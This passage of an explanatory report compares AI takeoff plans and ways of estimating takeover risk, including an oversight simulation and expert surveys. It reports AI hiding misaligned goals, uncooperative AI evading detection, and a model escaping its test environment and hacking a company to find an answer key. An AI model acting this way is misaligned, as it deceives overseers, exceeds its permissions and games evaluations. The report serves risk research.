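
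Alexander concedes that an agreement of this kind becomes impossible once university-grade hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, though he expects that to take decades. In the comments on Zvi's article, a defender of the forecast argued that sudden leaps that work with far less computing power than the leading companies use have been rare, but would worry more if there were reason to think far more effort would go into finding them under Plan A. The scenario seems to provide such a reason, since from 2035 huge numbers of AIs as capable as top human experts work on alignment, and some of them could come across better algorithms. These AIs work in monitored data centres, so the plan relies on the monitors to recognise such a discovery and keep it from spreading.

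### Models and political judgement

A model can estimate how fast research would go under a given restriction, but not whether a government will adopt the restriction or how long it will keep it. Estimates of takeoff length under each plan therefore combine the model's output with a separate estimate of what governments will do, and how much each contributes varies by plan.

| Source of delay | What a model can supply | What forecasters have to judge |
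|---|---|---|
| The leading company's lead | The pace at which rivals catch up | Whether the company would give up its lead |
| Domestic rules | The slowdown from less computing power or older models | How long the US would hold back if China didn't |
| Sabotage | The effect of lost chips on China's research | How much damage attacks would do, and how China would respond |
| Verified treaty | How long a secret project would take | How fast regulators raise the ceiling, and when the deal fails |

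The judgements are usually the more uncertain part. Larsen's 80% interval runs from 3.5 to 8, a little more than a factor of two. Alexander's two precedents for a treaty, about two years and about three decades, differ by a factor of around fifteen. Better measurements of software progress would therefore improve estimates of what a cap on computing power does, but most of the uncertainty about Plan A's six years would remain.

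## How are the probabilities of a good outcome produced?

A longer takeoff gives people more time to make AI safe, but there is no established formula for converting extra years into a chance of success. Some forecasters list the resources a plan would provide and judge how much they would help. Others break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, or simulate a contest between AI that cooperates with human oversight and AI that undermines it. All of these methods deal with loss of control, so forecasters need to make a further judgement to estimate the chance of a great future.

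### Judging from resources

Lifland's comparison lists estimates of safety resources alongside the probabilities. According to Hamamoto, the estimates for Plan D are 500,000 H100-years of computing power for safety (an H100-year is one H100 chip running for a year) and 200 researcher-years. The estimates for Plan A are 100 billion H100-years and one million researcher-years.

These figures fit the rest of the scenario reasonably well. If a leading company had 25 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents that AI research uses at the start of 2029, 500,000 H100-years would be 2% of its computing power for a year. Plan D by definition devotes at least 1% of resources to safety. Plan A's 100 billion H100-years is less than all the AI chips in the world in 2034 could provide in two years. A million researcher-years spread over a six-year takeoff would occupy about 170,000 people at a time.

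Lifland used judgement to get from these resources to the 25% and 72% chances of avoiding takeover. The team's other writing gives some of the reasons. For example, *AI 2040* objects to Plan C because a slowdown of a few months would leave safety teams too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work.

Kokotajlo gives a fuller argument for expecting alignment to take more than a year in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realize that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the worst faults and fix them one by one. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. The safety measures themselves may also take time.

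He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers working alone. But if they first built trustworthy AIs as good as human researchers, a billion of them thinking 100 times as fast as people might plausibly finish the job in a few years. Those AIs would do 100 billion years of thinking in one year, so the million researcher-years in Lifland's comparison presumably includes only human work. On this view, whether the first AI researchers are honest matters more to success than the total amount of work.

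Kokotajlo also cites a chance of about 15% of total catastrophe under Plan A. *AI 2040* gives estimates of 19% to 30% for misaligned takeover under the plan. Either Kokotajlo's figure is for a better version of the plan, or it covers only the worst kinds of takeover.

### What the resource figures imply

The published numbers are enough to estimate what Lifland's probabilities imply about the difficulty of alignment, though he used a different method to produce those probabilities.

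The odds of avoiding takeover are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Plan D's 25% chance gives odds of 0.33, and Plan A's 72% chance gives odds of 2.57, which are about 7.7 times better. Plan A also has 200,000 times as much safety computing. If each tenfold increase in computing improves the odds by the same factor, that factor is about 1.5. Researcher-years rise only 5,000-fold, so the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.7 for each tenfold increase in researcher-years.

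The alternative is to suppose that alignment needs some fixed but unknown amount of computing power, and that a plan avoids takeover if it supplies at least that much. Forecasters who are unsure even of the order of magnitude often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The chance of success is then:

chance of avoiding takeover = Φ((log₁₀ C − m) / s)

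Here C is the safety computing a plan supplies, m is the middle estimate of the logarithm of the amount needed, s is the standard deviation in powers of ten, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. Plan D's 25% chance corresponds to a point 0.67 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and Plan A's 72% to a point 0.58 above it. The 5.3 powers of ten between the two plans therefore cover 1.26 standard deviations, so s is about 4.2. The middle estimate of the amount needed is about 350 million H100-years, 700 times what Plan D supplies.

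A standard deviation of four orders of magnitude means almost complete uncertainty about how hard alignment is. The 80% interval for the computing power needed runs from about 1,400 H100-years to about 90 trillion. Someone with this belief would give 1,000 H100-years a 9% chance of being enough, and 100 times Plan A's resources only an 85% chance.

A curve with two free parameters can fit any two points, so only the plans in between test it. Hamamoto gives no safety computing figures for those plans, but we can calculate how much each would need for the curve to match Lifland's probability. The table also includes a simpler rule based only on takeoff length, in which the odds rise from Plan D to Plan A as a fixed power of the number of years.

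| Plan | Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover | Chance predicted from takeoff length | Safety computing the curve requires, in H100-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25% | 25% (fitted) | 500,000 (published) |
| C | 40% | 27% | 30 million |
| C+ | 45% | 35% | 100 million |
| B | 50% | 42% (cyber), 54% (kinetic) | 350 million |
| A | 72% | 72% (fitted) | 100 billion (published) |

Takeoff length predicts the chance of a good outcome fairly well for Plan B but badly for Plan C. Plan C lasts only about five weeks longer than the race, yet Lifland puts its chance 15 points higher. More safety computing could explain part of this. In the Plan C chapter, the companies offer to devote 20% of their computing power to safety. A company with 25 million chips would then use 5.5 million H100-years for safety over the takeoff, for which the curve gives a 33% chance. If the company had two and a half times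 as many chips by 2030, the curve would give 37%, which is close to Lifland's 40%. The rest could be because a company that would slow down voluntarily would probably be more careful in other ways too.

Plan B is harder to explain by computing power alone. The United States would need about 120 to 175 million chips working on safety at any one time to supply 350 million H100-years in two or three years. That is more than the world uses for AI research at the start of 2029, although the stock of chips grows quickly.

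The reconstruction also treats computing power as the only obstacle, although a plan can fail because a treaty collapses or officials misunderstand the evidence. If a fifth of attempts would end in takeover however much computing power went to safety, the same two probabilities would imply a standard deviation of about 3 instead of 4.2. Part of the apparent uncertainty about alignment may therefore be uncertainty about politics.

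More computing power can even do harm if the agreement collapses and the chips are used for racing again. The threat to destroy data centres is meant to prevent this, but Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the threat might not deter the United States if it were ahead, because it could copy its models and algorithms elsewhere before an attack. The deal would then last only while both governments stayed convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was unacceptably dangerous, and a new president might not share that view.

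Safety also seems to rise more steeply with effort in other people's estimates. Greenblatt (2025) gave a takeover risk of 75% for his worst plan and 7% for his best, which implies a 40-fold improvement in the odds of avoiding takeover. Lifland's odds improve less than eightfold, although his starting plan already includes some safety work.

### Multiplying steps

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

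| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways than to build a flawed but attractive version | 40% | 21% |
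| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and in 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest increases in the individual probabilities can double the product. For example, it reaches 10% if the first five probabilities rise to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% and the last is unchanged.

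His 5% isn't comparable with Lifland's 75% risk of takeover under Plan D, partly because it includes the chance that nobody builds such AI by 2070. Comparisons of strategies usually assume that somebody does. Leaving out the first two premises, and the last one because it concerns what follows a takeover, gives a risk of 10.4%, still far below 75%. The remaining three premises would have to average about 91% to reach Lifland's 75% for Plan D, and about 65% to reach his 28% for Plan A.

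A plan might work by making one or more of the three premises less likely. Better alignment research lowers the probability of the third, because it makes safe AI easier to build. Careful testing before release lowers the fourth. Stronger computer security, and other AI systems able to contain a dangerous one, lower the fifth. A reviewer of Carlsmith's report thought Carlsmith had underestimated this last kind of protection, since a dangerous system would appear in a world full of other advanced AI systems and competing people and governments. A reader who agrees can lower the fifth probability without changing the others.

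Critics of the method say that multiplying a long chain of premises tends to make the answer too low. People dislike giving a probability close to 100%, and the effect of this caution grows with each premise. If six premises should each get 95%, their product is 74%, but a forecaster who writes 85% for each gets only 38%. Forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. If two events always happen together and each has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 50%, but multiplying the two unconditional figures gives 25%. A single chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome, such as humans handing over control gradually without any AI seizing it.

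The bias goes the other way when the steps lead to success. Under Plan A, inspectors must be able to detect cheating, the agreement must last, developers must contain AI they don't yet trust, and researchers must solve alignment. A forecaster who gives each of these 85% gets a 52% chance of avoiding takeover. To reach Lifland's 72%, the four probabilities would have to average about 92%. So whether multiplication makes the future look safe or dangerous depends partly on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps. Forecasters can check for this bias by estimating both outcomes this way and seeing whether the two probabilities add up to about 100%.

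### Simulating oversight

Multiplying probabilities treats each step as if it happened once. But AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI, so both small faults and good behaviour could spread from one generation to the next. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a simulation of this feedback. The group says that, as far as it knows, this is the first quantitative treatment of the race between AI and its overseers.

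The model divides the AI labour that builds new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that help people oversee and correct AI. Uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee and correct. At the start, 5% of the labour is uncooperative, and the share then changes according to this equation:

change in q = γ × (F − q)

Here q is the uncooperative share of existing labour, F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ is how quickly new systems replace old ones. EleutherAI sets γ at 1.75, based on major model releases about every six months. q grows whenever F is larger than q.

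Three things determine F:

- **Leakage.** Cooperative AI and human developers sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident. The reverse doesn't happen in the model, because mistakes seldom make a system more cooperative.
- **Reproduction.** Uncooperative systems also pass on their traits. EleutherAI's central assumption is that they do so as effectively as cooperative systems, but its simulations sample a wide range on either side.
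- **Repair.** Developers remove the misbehaviour that they have both found and fixed. People and cooperative AI improve detection, while uncooperative AI works on evading it. Growing automation also makes behaviour harder to check even if no AI tries to hide anything.

A stripped-down version gives a feel for how these forces balance. Suppose the two pools reproduce equally well, repaired labour becomes cooperative, and the human contribution has become negligible. If L is the leakage rate and f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, the uncooperative share settles where production matches the existing share:

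q = (1 − f)L / (f + L − fL)

The values below are invented for illustration and are not EleutherAI's estimates.

| Leakage | 10% fixed | 25% fixed | 50% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 26% | 11% | 4% |
| 8% | 42% | 19% | 7% |
| 16% | 59% | 32% | 14% |

If developers fix nothing, even a tiny leak eventually makes all the labour uncooperative, because none of it becomes cooperative again. The uncooperative share also depends on how effectively each pool reproduces. With 8% leakage and 25% fixed, it settles at 19% if the pools reproduce equally well, 12% if uncooperative systems reproduce 30% less effectively, and 33% if they reproduce 30% more effectively.

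In the full model, the fraction fixed changes over time, and some repairs destroy labour instead of redirecting it. With EleutherAI's central inputs, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, though it says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The share would fall just below 10% if leakage were halved, if uncooperative systems reproduced about 30% less effectively, or if detection and repair were three to six times more effective. With slightly more pessimistic inputs, uncooperative systems take over the whole labour pool. An online version has a slider for every input and maps which combinations lead to which outcome.

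EleutherAI also ran many simulations with inputs drawn from its ranges, and these showed no single moment at which people lost control. Among the simulations that ended with more than 20% uncooperative labour, half crossed that level by the time AI labour was ten times human labour, about 1.4 years after the two were equal. The fastest quarter crossed it within about five months of the two being equal, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

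These results aren't probabilities of takeover. The fraction of simulations that end above 10% would not be one either, because it depends on the ranges chosen for inputs such as leakage, for which EleutherAI says the evidence is weak. The model also keeps policy fixed, even if developers see misbehaviour rising. It is least reliable when the uncooperative pool is large, because it leaves out attempts by that pool to sabotage or capture cooperative AI, and emergency responses by people.

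The model's biggest simplification may be that it counts all present-day misbehaviour as the kind that spreads. Most of it doesn't spread yet, so the model could be far too pessimistic. But some uncooperative systems might spread their traits much more effectively than average, and the model doesn't account for them because it uses a single average.

The simulation measures progress by the growth of AI labour, not by calendar time, so a slower takeoff follows the same path over more years and ends in the same place. This is awkward for estimates based on takeoff length, because extra time helps only if people use it to improve oversight faster relative to automation. That could happen under Plan A, where safety work grows far more than takeoff length does, but a pause followed by a return to the old balance of effort would achieve little. EleutherAI does agree with *AI 2027* that if leakage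 is as high as the scenario implies, restoring cooperation would take a large slowdown.

EleutherAI's central case is also more hopeful about moderate effort than the lognormal curve is. On that curve, six times as much safety computing as in Plan D raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 25% to only about 31%. In EleutherAI's central case, making detection and repair up to six times more effective is enough to cross the safety line. Six times the spending may bring much less than six times the effectiveness. Still, the difference suggests that the effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the amount each plan provides.

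The simulation makes predictions that people can check before any takeover, which a bare probability does not. It predicts that newer tests will find misbehaviour that older tests missed in the same model, and EleutherAI found support for this in Anthropic's published reports on its models. It also predicts that misbehaviour will begin to rise faster once AI does most of the development. But observed misbehaviour would be an imperfect warning, because every safe path in the simulations looks almost the same as a dangerous one.

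### From avoiding takeover to a great future

EleutherAI doesn't try to model whether the outcome is good overall. That would also require the chance of a great future given that humanity avoids takeover, for which Lifland's median estimates range from 40% (Plan D) to 58% (Plan A).

Dictatorship and war could account for much of the gap. *AI 2040* argues that Plan D is "atrocious" partly because a chief executive or president would be too tempted to seize power, and partly because China, Russia and other powers might go to war if they saw the United States about to gain overwhelming superiority. Plan A should reduce both dangers, since dozens of companies reach the frontier together and outsiders can see what values developers give their AIs.

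People could also waste a safe and peaceful future. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists several ways this might happen. AI-made propaganda could damage people's ability to tell what is true, or change their values in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection. Societies could hand control to AI with hastily chosen values, and then be unable to reconsider. Power could go to people who, even after careful thought, don't care much about others.

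How much of this rules out a *great* future depends on what the forecaster values. Even the successful Plan A scenario is very unequal. By 2035 every American adult receives about $1 million a year from taxes on chips and robots, while people in other countries receive an average of $9,000. The authors call this a concession to political reality and don't consider it fair. Forecasters might disagree about whether such inequality is a temporary flaw in a great future or a sign that the future won't be great.

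Forethought estimates how the value of a takeover-free future varies with the date at which AI fully automates AI research. It puts the value 30–50% higher if this happens by the end of 2035 than if it happens by the end of 2027, and 55–90% higher than if it happens by the end of 2045. An early date is worse mainly because it raises the risk that a few people seize power, and a late one mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to control more of the future. Forethought presents these figures as rough and has limited confidence in them.

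Lifland's ratio is 46% higher under Plan A than under Plan D, which falls within the first of Forethought's ranges. This is weak confirmation, because Forethought compares dates rather than plans and measures the average value of the future, while Lifland counts only futures good enough to be called great. Some of Forethought's reasons still apply to Plan A, which would deliberately slow takeoff. Later automation probably also comes with a slower takeoff, which gives institutions more warning and more time to use AI for help with their decisions.

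A longer transition also leaves more time for other disasters. Forethought points out that the years just before superintelligence may carry an unusually high risk of engineered pandemics and great-power war. If that risk is 1% a year, Plan A would add about 5 percentage points to the chance of such a disaster, because its takeoff is about five years longer than Plan D's. Plan A might still be much safer, since it is partly meant to prevent a war, but the calculation has to include the risk from those extra years.

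Using medians can also distort the ratios badly. Imagine three equally likely versions of Plan A:

| Version | Avoids takeover | Great future |
|---|---|---|
| Well run | 95% | 45% |
| Typical | 72% | 42% |
| Ends in dictatorship | 70% | 5% |

The medians match Lifland's and put the ratio of the chance of a great future to the chance of avoiding takeover at 58%. But the average chances are 31% and 79%, so the true ratio is 39%. The medians understate how often a future that avoids takeover goes wrong in another way.

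Dividing one figure by the other also assumes that a misaligned takeover can never lead to a great future. Carlsmith's last premise leaves a 5% chance that losing control isn't an existential catastrophe. If all of those cases turned out great, they would account for nearly 4 percentage points of Plan D's 10% chance of a great future. The ratio for Plan D would fall from 40% to 25%, while the ratio for Plan A would barely change, at 56%. This assumption is extreme, since an outcome can avoid catastrophe without being great, but it shows that the ratio for a dangerous plan is sensitive to how takeovers turn out.

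The split still helps show where further effort would do the most good. Forethought separates work that reduces the risk of takeover from work that improves the future if there is no takeover. With Lifland's figures, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point under Plan D adds 0.4 points to the chance of a great future, while raising the ratio by one point adds only 0.25. Under Plan A, the gains are 0.58 and 0.72 points, so raising the ratio adds more. Preventing dictatorship, war and hasty decisions about values therefore matters more, relative to preventing takeover, under Plan A, the safer plan.

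## How far do experts disagree, and why?

*AI 2040* has six authors, who share a recommendation, a set of capability levels and much of their modelling, but disagree widely about how dangerous the alternatives to Plan A are. Hamamoto reports that Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of misaligned takeover under Plan C, the slowdown by the leading company, at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Greenblatt at about 20%. In his comparison, Lifland gives a median of 60% for the same plan, perhaps because that estimate covers worse versions of the plan than the one in the scenario.

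The authors disagree at least as much about the race, but much less about the treaty. The last column below shows the most optimistic author's odds of avoiding takeover divided by the most pessimistic author's.

| Plan | Lowest chance of avoiding takeover | Highest chance | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: race | 10% (Kokotajlo) | 55% (Greenblatt) | 11 |
| C: slowdown by the leading company | about 30% (Larsen, Kokotajlo) | about 80% (Greenblatt) | about 9 |
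| A: verified international slowdown | 70% | 81% | 1.8 |

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt wrote the same document, but under Plan D Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 10% and Greenblatt puts it at 55%. Their odds, 1 to 9 and 11 to 9, differ 11-fold, which is more than the 7.7-fold difference between Lifland's odds for Plan D and Plan A, the worst and best plans in Lifland's table. In percentage points the two gaps are about equal, at 45 and 47. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's figures also rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's medians, so the two may have had somewhat different races in mind.

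The near-agreement about Plan A is harder to explain. Every author puts the chance of avoiding takeover under that plan between 70% and 81%. If they differed only about how hard alignment is, and switching from Plan D to Plan A improved everyone's odds by Lifland's factor of 7.7, Kokotajlo's chance would rise from 10% to 46% and Greenblatt's from 55% to 90%. Instead, Kokotajlo must think the switch improves the odds at least 21-fold, and Greenblatt at most 3.5-fold. They may both believe that the extra years would probably be enough even if alignment is hard, and that most of the remaining danger is political. Or they may have influenced each other most on the plan they discussed longest.

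Kokotajlo's estimates imply that switching from the race to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding AI takeover by 60 to 71 percentage points, while Greenblatt's imply an increase of only 15 to 26. Both recommend the plan, but Greenblatt has less reason to accept major drawbacks for it.

### What surveys have found

Surveys cover many more people, but most of them don't ask about a particular strategy, so respondents have to average over what they expect governments and companies to do. Suppose two people both accept Lifland's figures. One is certain there will be a race and puts the risk of takeover at 75%. The other thinks a race and a verified treaty are equally likely and puts it at about 52%. Their answers look like a disagreement about AI, although they differ only in which political outcome they expect.

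Several of the main surveys come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated their forecasts in teams. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about politics and economics. The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth round.

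| Respondents | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | June–October 2022 | The same | Median 3% |
| 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI venues | Autumn 2023 | Humans fail to control advanced AI, causing extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | Just over half gave 10% or more |
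| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which over 10% of people die within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |

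Much of the spread in experts' estimates comes from their being about different events, which range from a serious accident to extinction. For example, people could be permanently disempowered without anyone being killed, and a catastrophe as LEAP defines it doesn't have to involve a takeover.

Superforecasters seem to be more skeptical than AI experts mainly about whether harm from AI would grow until it killed everyone. In the 2022 tournament, held before ChatGPT's release, they gave extinction from AI about an eighth of the probability that AI experts did. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13%, nearly six times their figure for extinction. In 2026, LEAP's superforecasters considered a major harm event slightly more likely than its experts did.

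The safety leaders answered before a private summit, and the figures include only those who agreed to make their answers public. They disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 14% to 50%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more. Yet most of them were more optimistic than the *AI 2040* team. Combining that team's odds for each plan with Lifland's outcome estimates gives a 61% chance of takeover, well above the leaders' median of 25% for disaster from any cause. Different assumptions about timing can't explain much of the gap. Lifland's figures assume that someone is attempting one of the plans from early 2029, and although the leaders could allow for advanced AI arriving much later or not at all, their median date for AI able to do over 90% of jobs was 2033.

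Some of the leaders also understood disempowerment differently. One said they would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but not necessarily bad. The leaders' median is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that the future goes badly.

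LEAP's questions about catastrophe are conditional on the speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The experts' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the slow scenario is 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, it is 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Respondents on both sides said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt.

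The fivefold difference by 2050 and 2100 doesn't measure what a slowdown would achieve, because AI might progress slowly if the technology stalls, and that world would differ from one in which governments hold AI back. Slow progress up to 2030 also doesn't have to mean a slow century. Under Plan A, AI would be fairly limited in 2030 but would match top experts by 2035.

The survey that comes closest to asking about strategy is from outside the AI field. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expect systems resembling human-level AI within a few years and superintelligence soon after. Its *Safety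 Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe was already at or above the highest they would accept to keep America's lead.

That answer depends on both how likely people think a catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept. Someone who expects a 2% chance of catastrophe but would accept only 1% is in the 61%, while someone who expects 20% but would accept 30% is not. The answer therefore suggests unease about racing among people who take competition with rival states seriously, but we can't tell from it whether they agree with Lifland or with LEAP's experts about the size of the danger.

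Surveys that focus on extinction can also miss other reasons the future might not be great. Among the safety leaders, 43 of 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, while the group on average leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. LEAP's experts estimated that, if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

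### An attempt to settle the disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI risk, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. It wanted to test whether people with opposed views could persuade one another, or at least agree on what evidence would change their minds.

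Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Over the project, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups' odds still differed about 200-fold at the end, and many participants did not attribute the changes in their estimates to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

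One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theory. If none appeared by 2030, the concerned group would relax somewhat, because AI would have improved for years without developing those abilities. But Forecasting Research Institute researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents, or about 5% of the gap.

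More recent events have supplied some of the evidence the sceptics wanted. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo cites an OpenAI model that used unknown security flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key. This was a failure of control, but the model was pursuing a test score. The crucial question was about self-copying and resistance to shutdown.

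The groups also found different evidence important. The concerned participants' most informative questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Evidence about near-term economic effects and progress in many ordinary capabilities, which people often argue about, would have changed few minds. One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their estimates.

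The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed much more about the long run. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450.

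In effect, the sceptics expected an impact takeoff lasting centuries. That figure needs caution, because people could reasonably disagree about what "replace" means. For example, it isn't clear whether AI would have replaced humans in a world where everyone follows the advice of AI systems that serve them faithfully. Rosenberg and colleagues list four disagreements that remained:

- how long AI will take to far surpass people in every relevant field
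- how often AI will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every living person would still be difficult for advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger.

The institute recruited people for holding opposed views, so the 200-fold gap does not measure typical disagreement among experts. The gap also shows, more generally, that weeks of serious argument can leave such views almost unchanged.

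### How wording changes the answers

LEAP's first results present a survey figure as a probability that nobody gave. In 2025 the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what share of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for reality. Experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

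Readers objected that a share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. Another sees a 20% chance of progress so fast that 75% of the panel would call it rapid, and an 80% chance of slower progress that only 10% would call rapid. The second panellist's average forecast is also 23% (0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%), so both give the same answer, although the first sees no chance of rapid progress and the second sees a 20% chance.

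One of the institute's researchers defended the design, arguing that whether progress counts as "rapid" is a matter of opinion, so asking how the panel will later judge it gives the question a definite answer and lets the institute reward accuracy. By early December 2025, however, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

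The correction also affects how people can use LEAP's 2026 results, which put the chance of catastrophe at 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. To combine these into an overall chance, readers need to know how likely each kind of progress is, and they can't use the 23% for that.

Panellists may also read the same description in opposite ways. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a working day. One critic thought this was close to human-level AI and far too ambitious for the lowest option. But the researcher who defended the survey said some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

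Even the format of an answer can greatly change people's estimates. In an earlier study by the institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When asked for odds of "1 in X" and shown examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, they gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples probably pulled some people towards tiny numbers, while percentages make it awkward to express anything well below 1%.

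Experts may also be influenced by other people's estimates. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts ended with a median of 3%. The superforecasters had the same list and ended with a median of 0.38%, so the list can't have determined everyone's answer. It might still have kept some experts closer to 5% than they would otherwise have been.

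### Sources of disagreement

Even people who agree about much else disagree about how hard alignment is. According to Zvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute admires the *AI 2040* scenario but doubts that Plan A would work as written. Soares expects people working on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. Kokotajlo bases his hopes for Plan A on that same collaboration, provided the first AI researchers are honest. Soares still sees some value in trying the plan, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether.

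Experts also disagree about how well alignment is going now. Some people at the safety leaders' summit thought the problem might be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the most worrying behaviour in current models. Others thought those models were misaligned enough to be an existential danger if they were more capable. Attendees also disagreed about whether handing alignment research to AI is a real strategy or only a hope. Since nobody has aligned a superintelligence, both sides are extrapolating from weaker systems.

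Expectations about speed matter too, but expected arrival dates for advanced AI explain little of the disagreement about risk. Safety leaders who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Squared, that means differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. The adversarial collaboration supports this, because both groups expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about what it would do next.

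The commentator Timothy Lee, whom Zvi quotes, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those who, like him, don't. Someone on Lee's side can accept a short takeoff to superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is much better than people at mental tasks, and still consider takeover unlikely, because that advantage might not be enough to defeat people. More precise forecasts of research speed would therefore not settle the disagreement.

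Forecasters also disagree about how governments and the public will respond. Some LEAP respondents thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A forecaster who expects this will think a major accident much more likely than a global catastrophe. The difference will be smaller for someone who expects the decisive failure to come without warning, or expects governments to ignore warnings while they race each other. LEAP's experts give an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

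People who accept most of the same facts can still disagree widely if they start from different places. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived so far. The concerned group began with the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Both groups were using base rates, meaning how often something happened in comparable cases, but they chose different sets of cases, and no rule determines which set AI belongs to.

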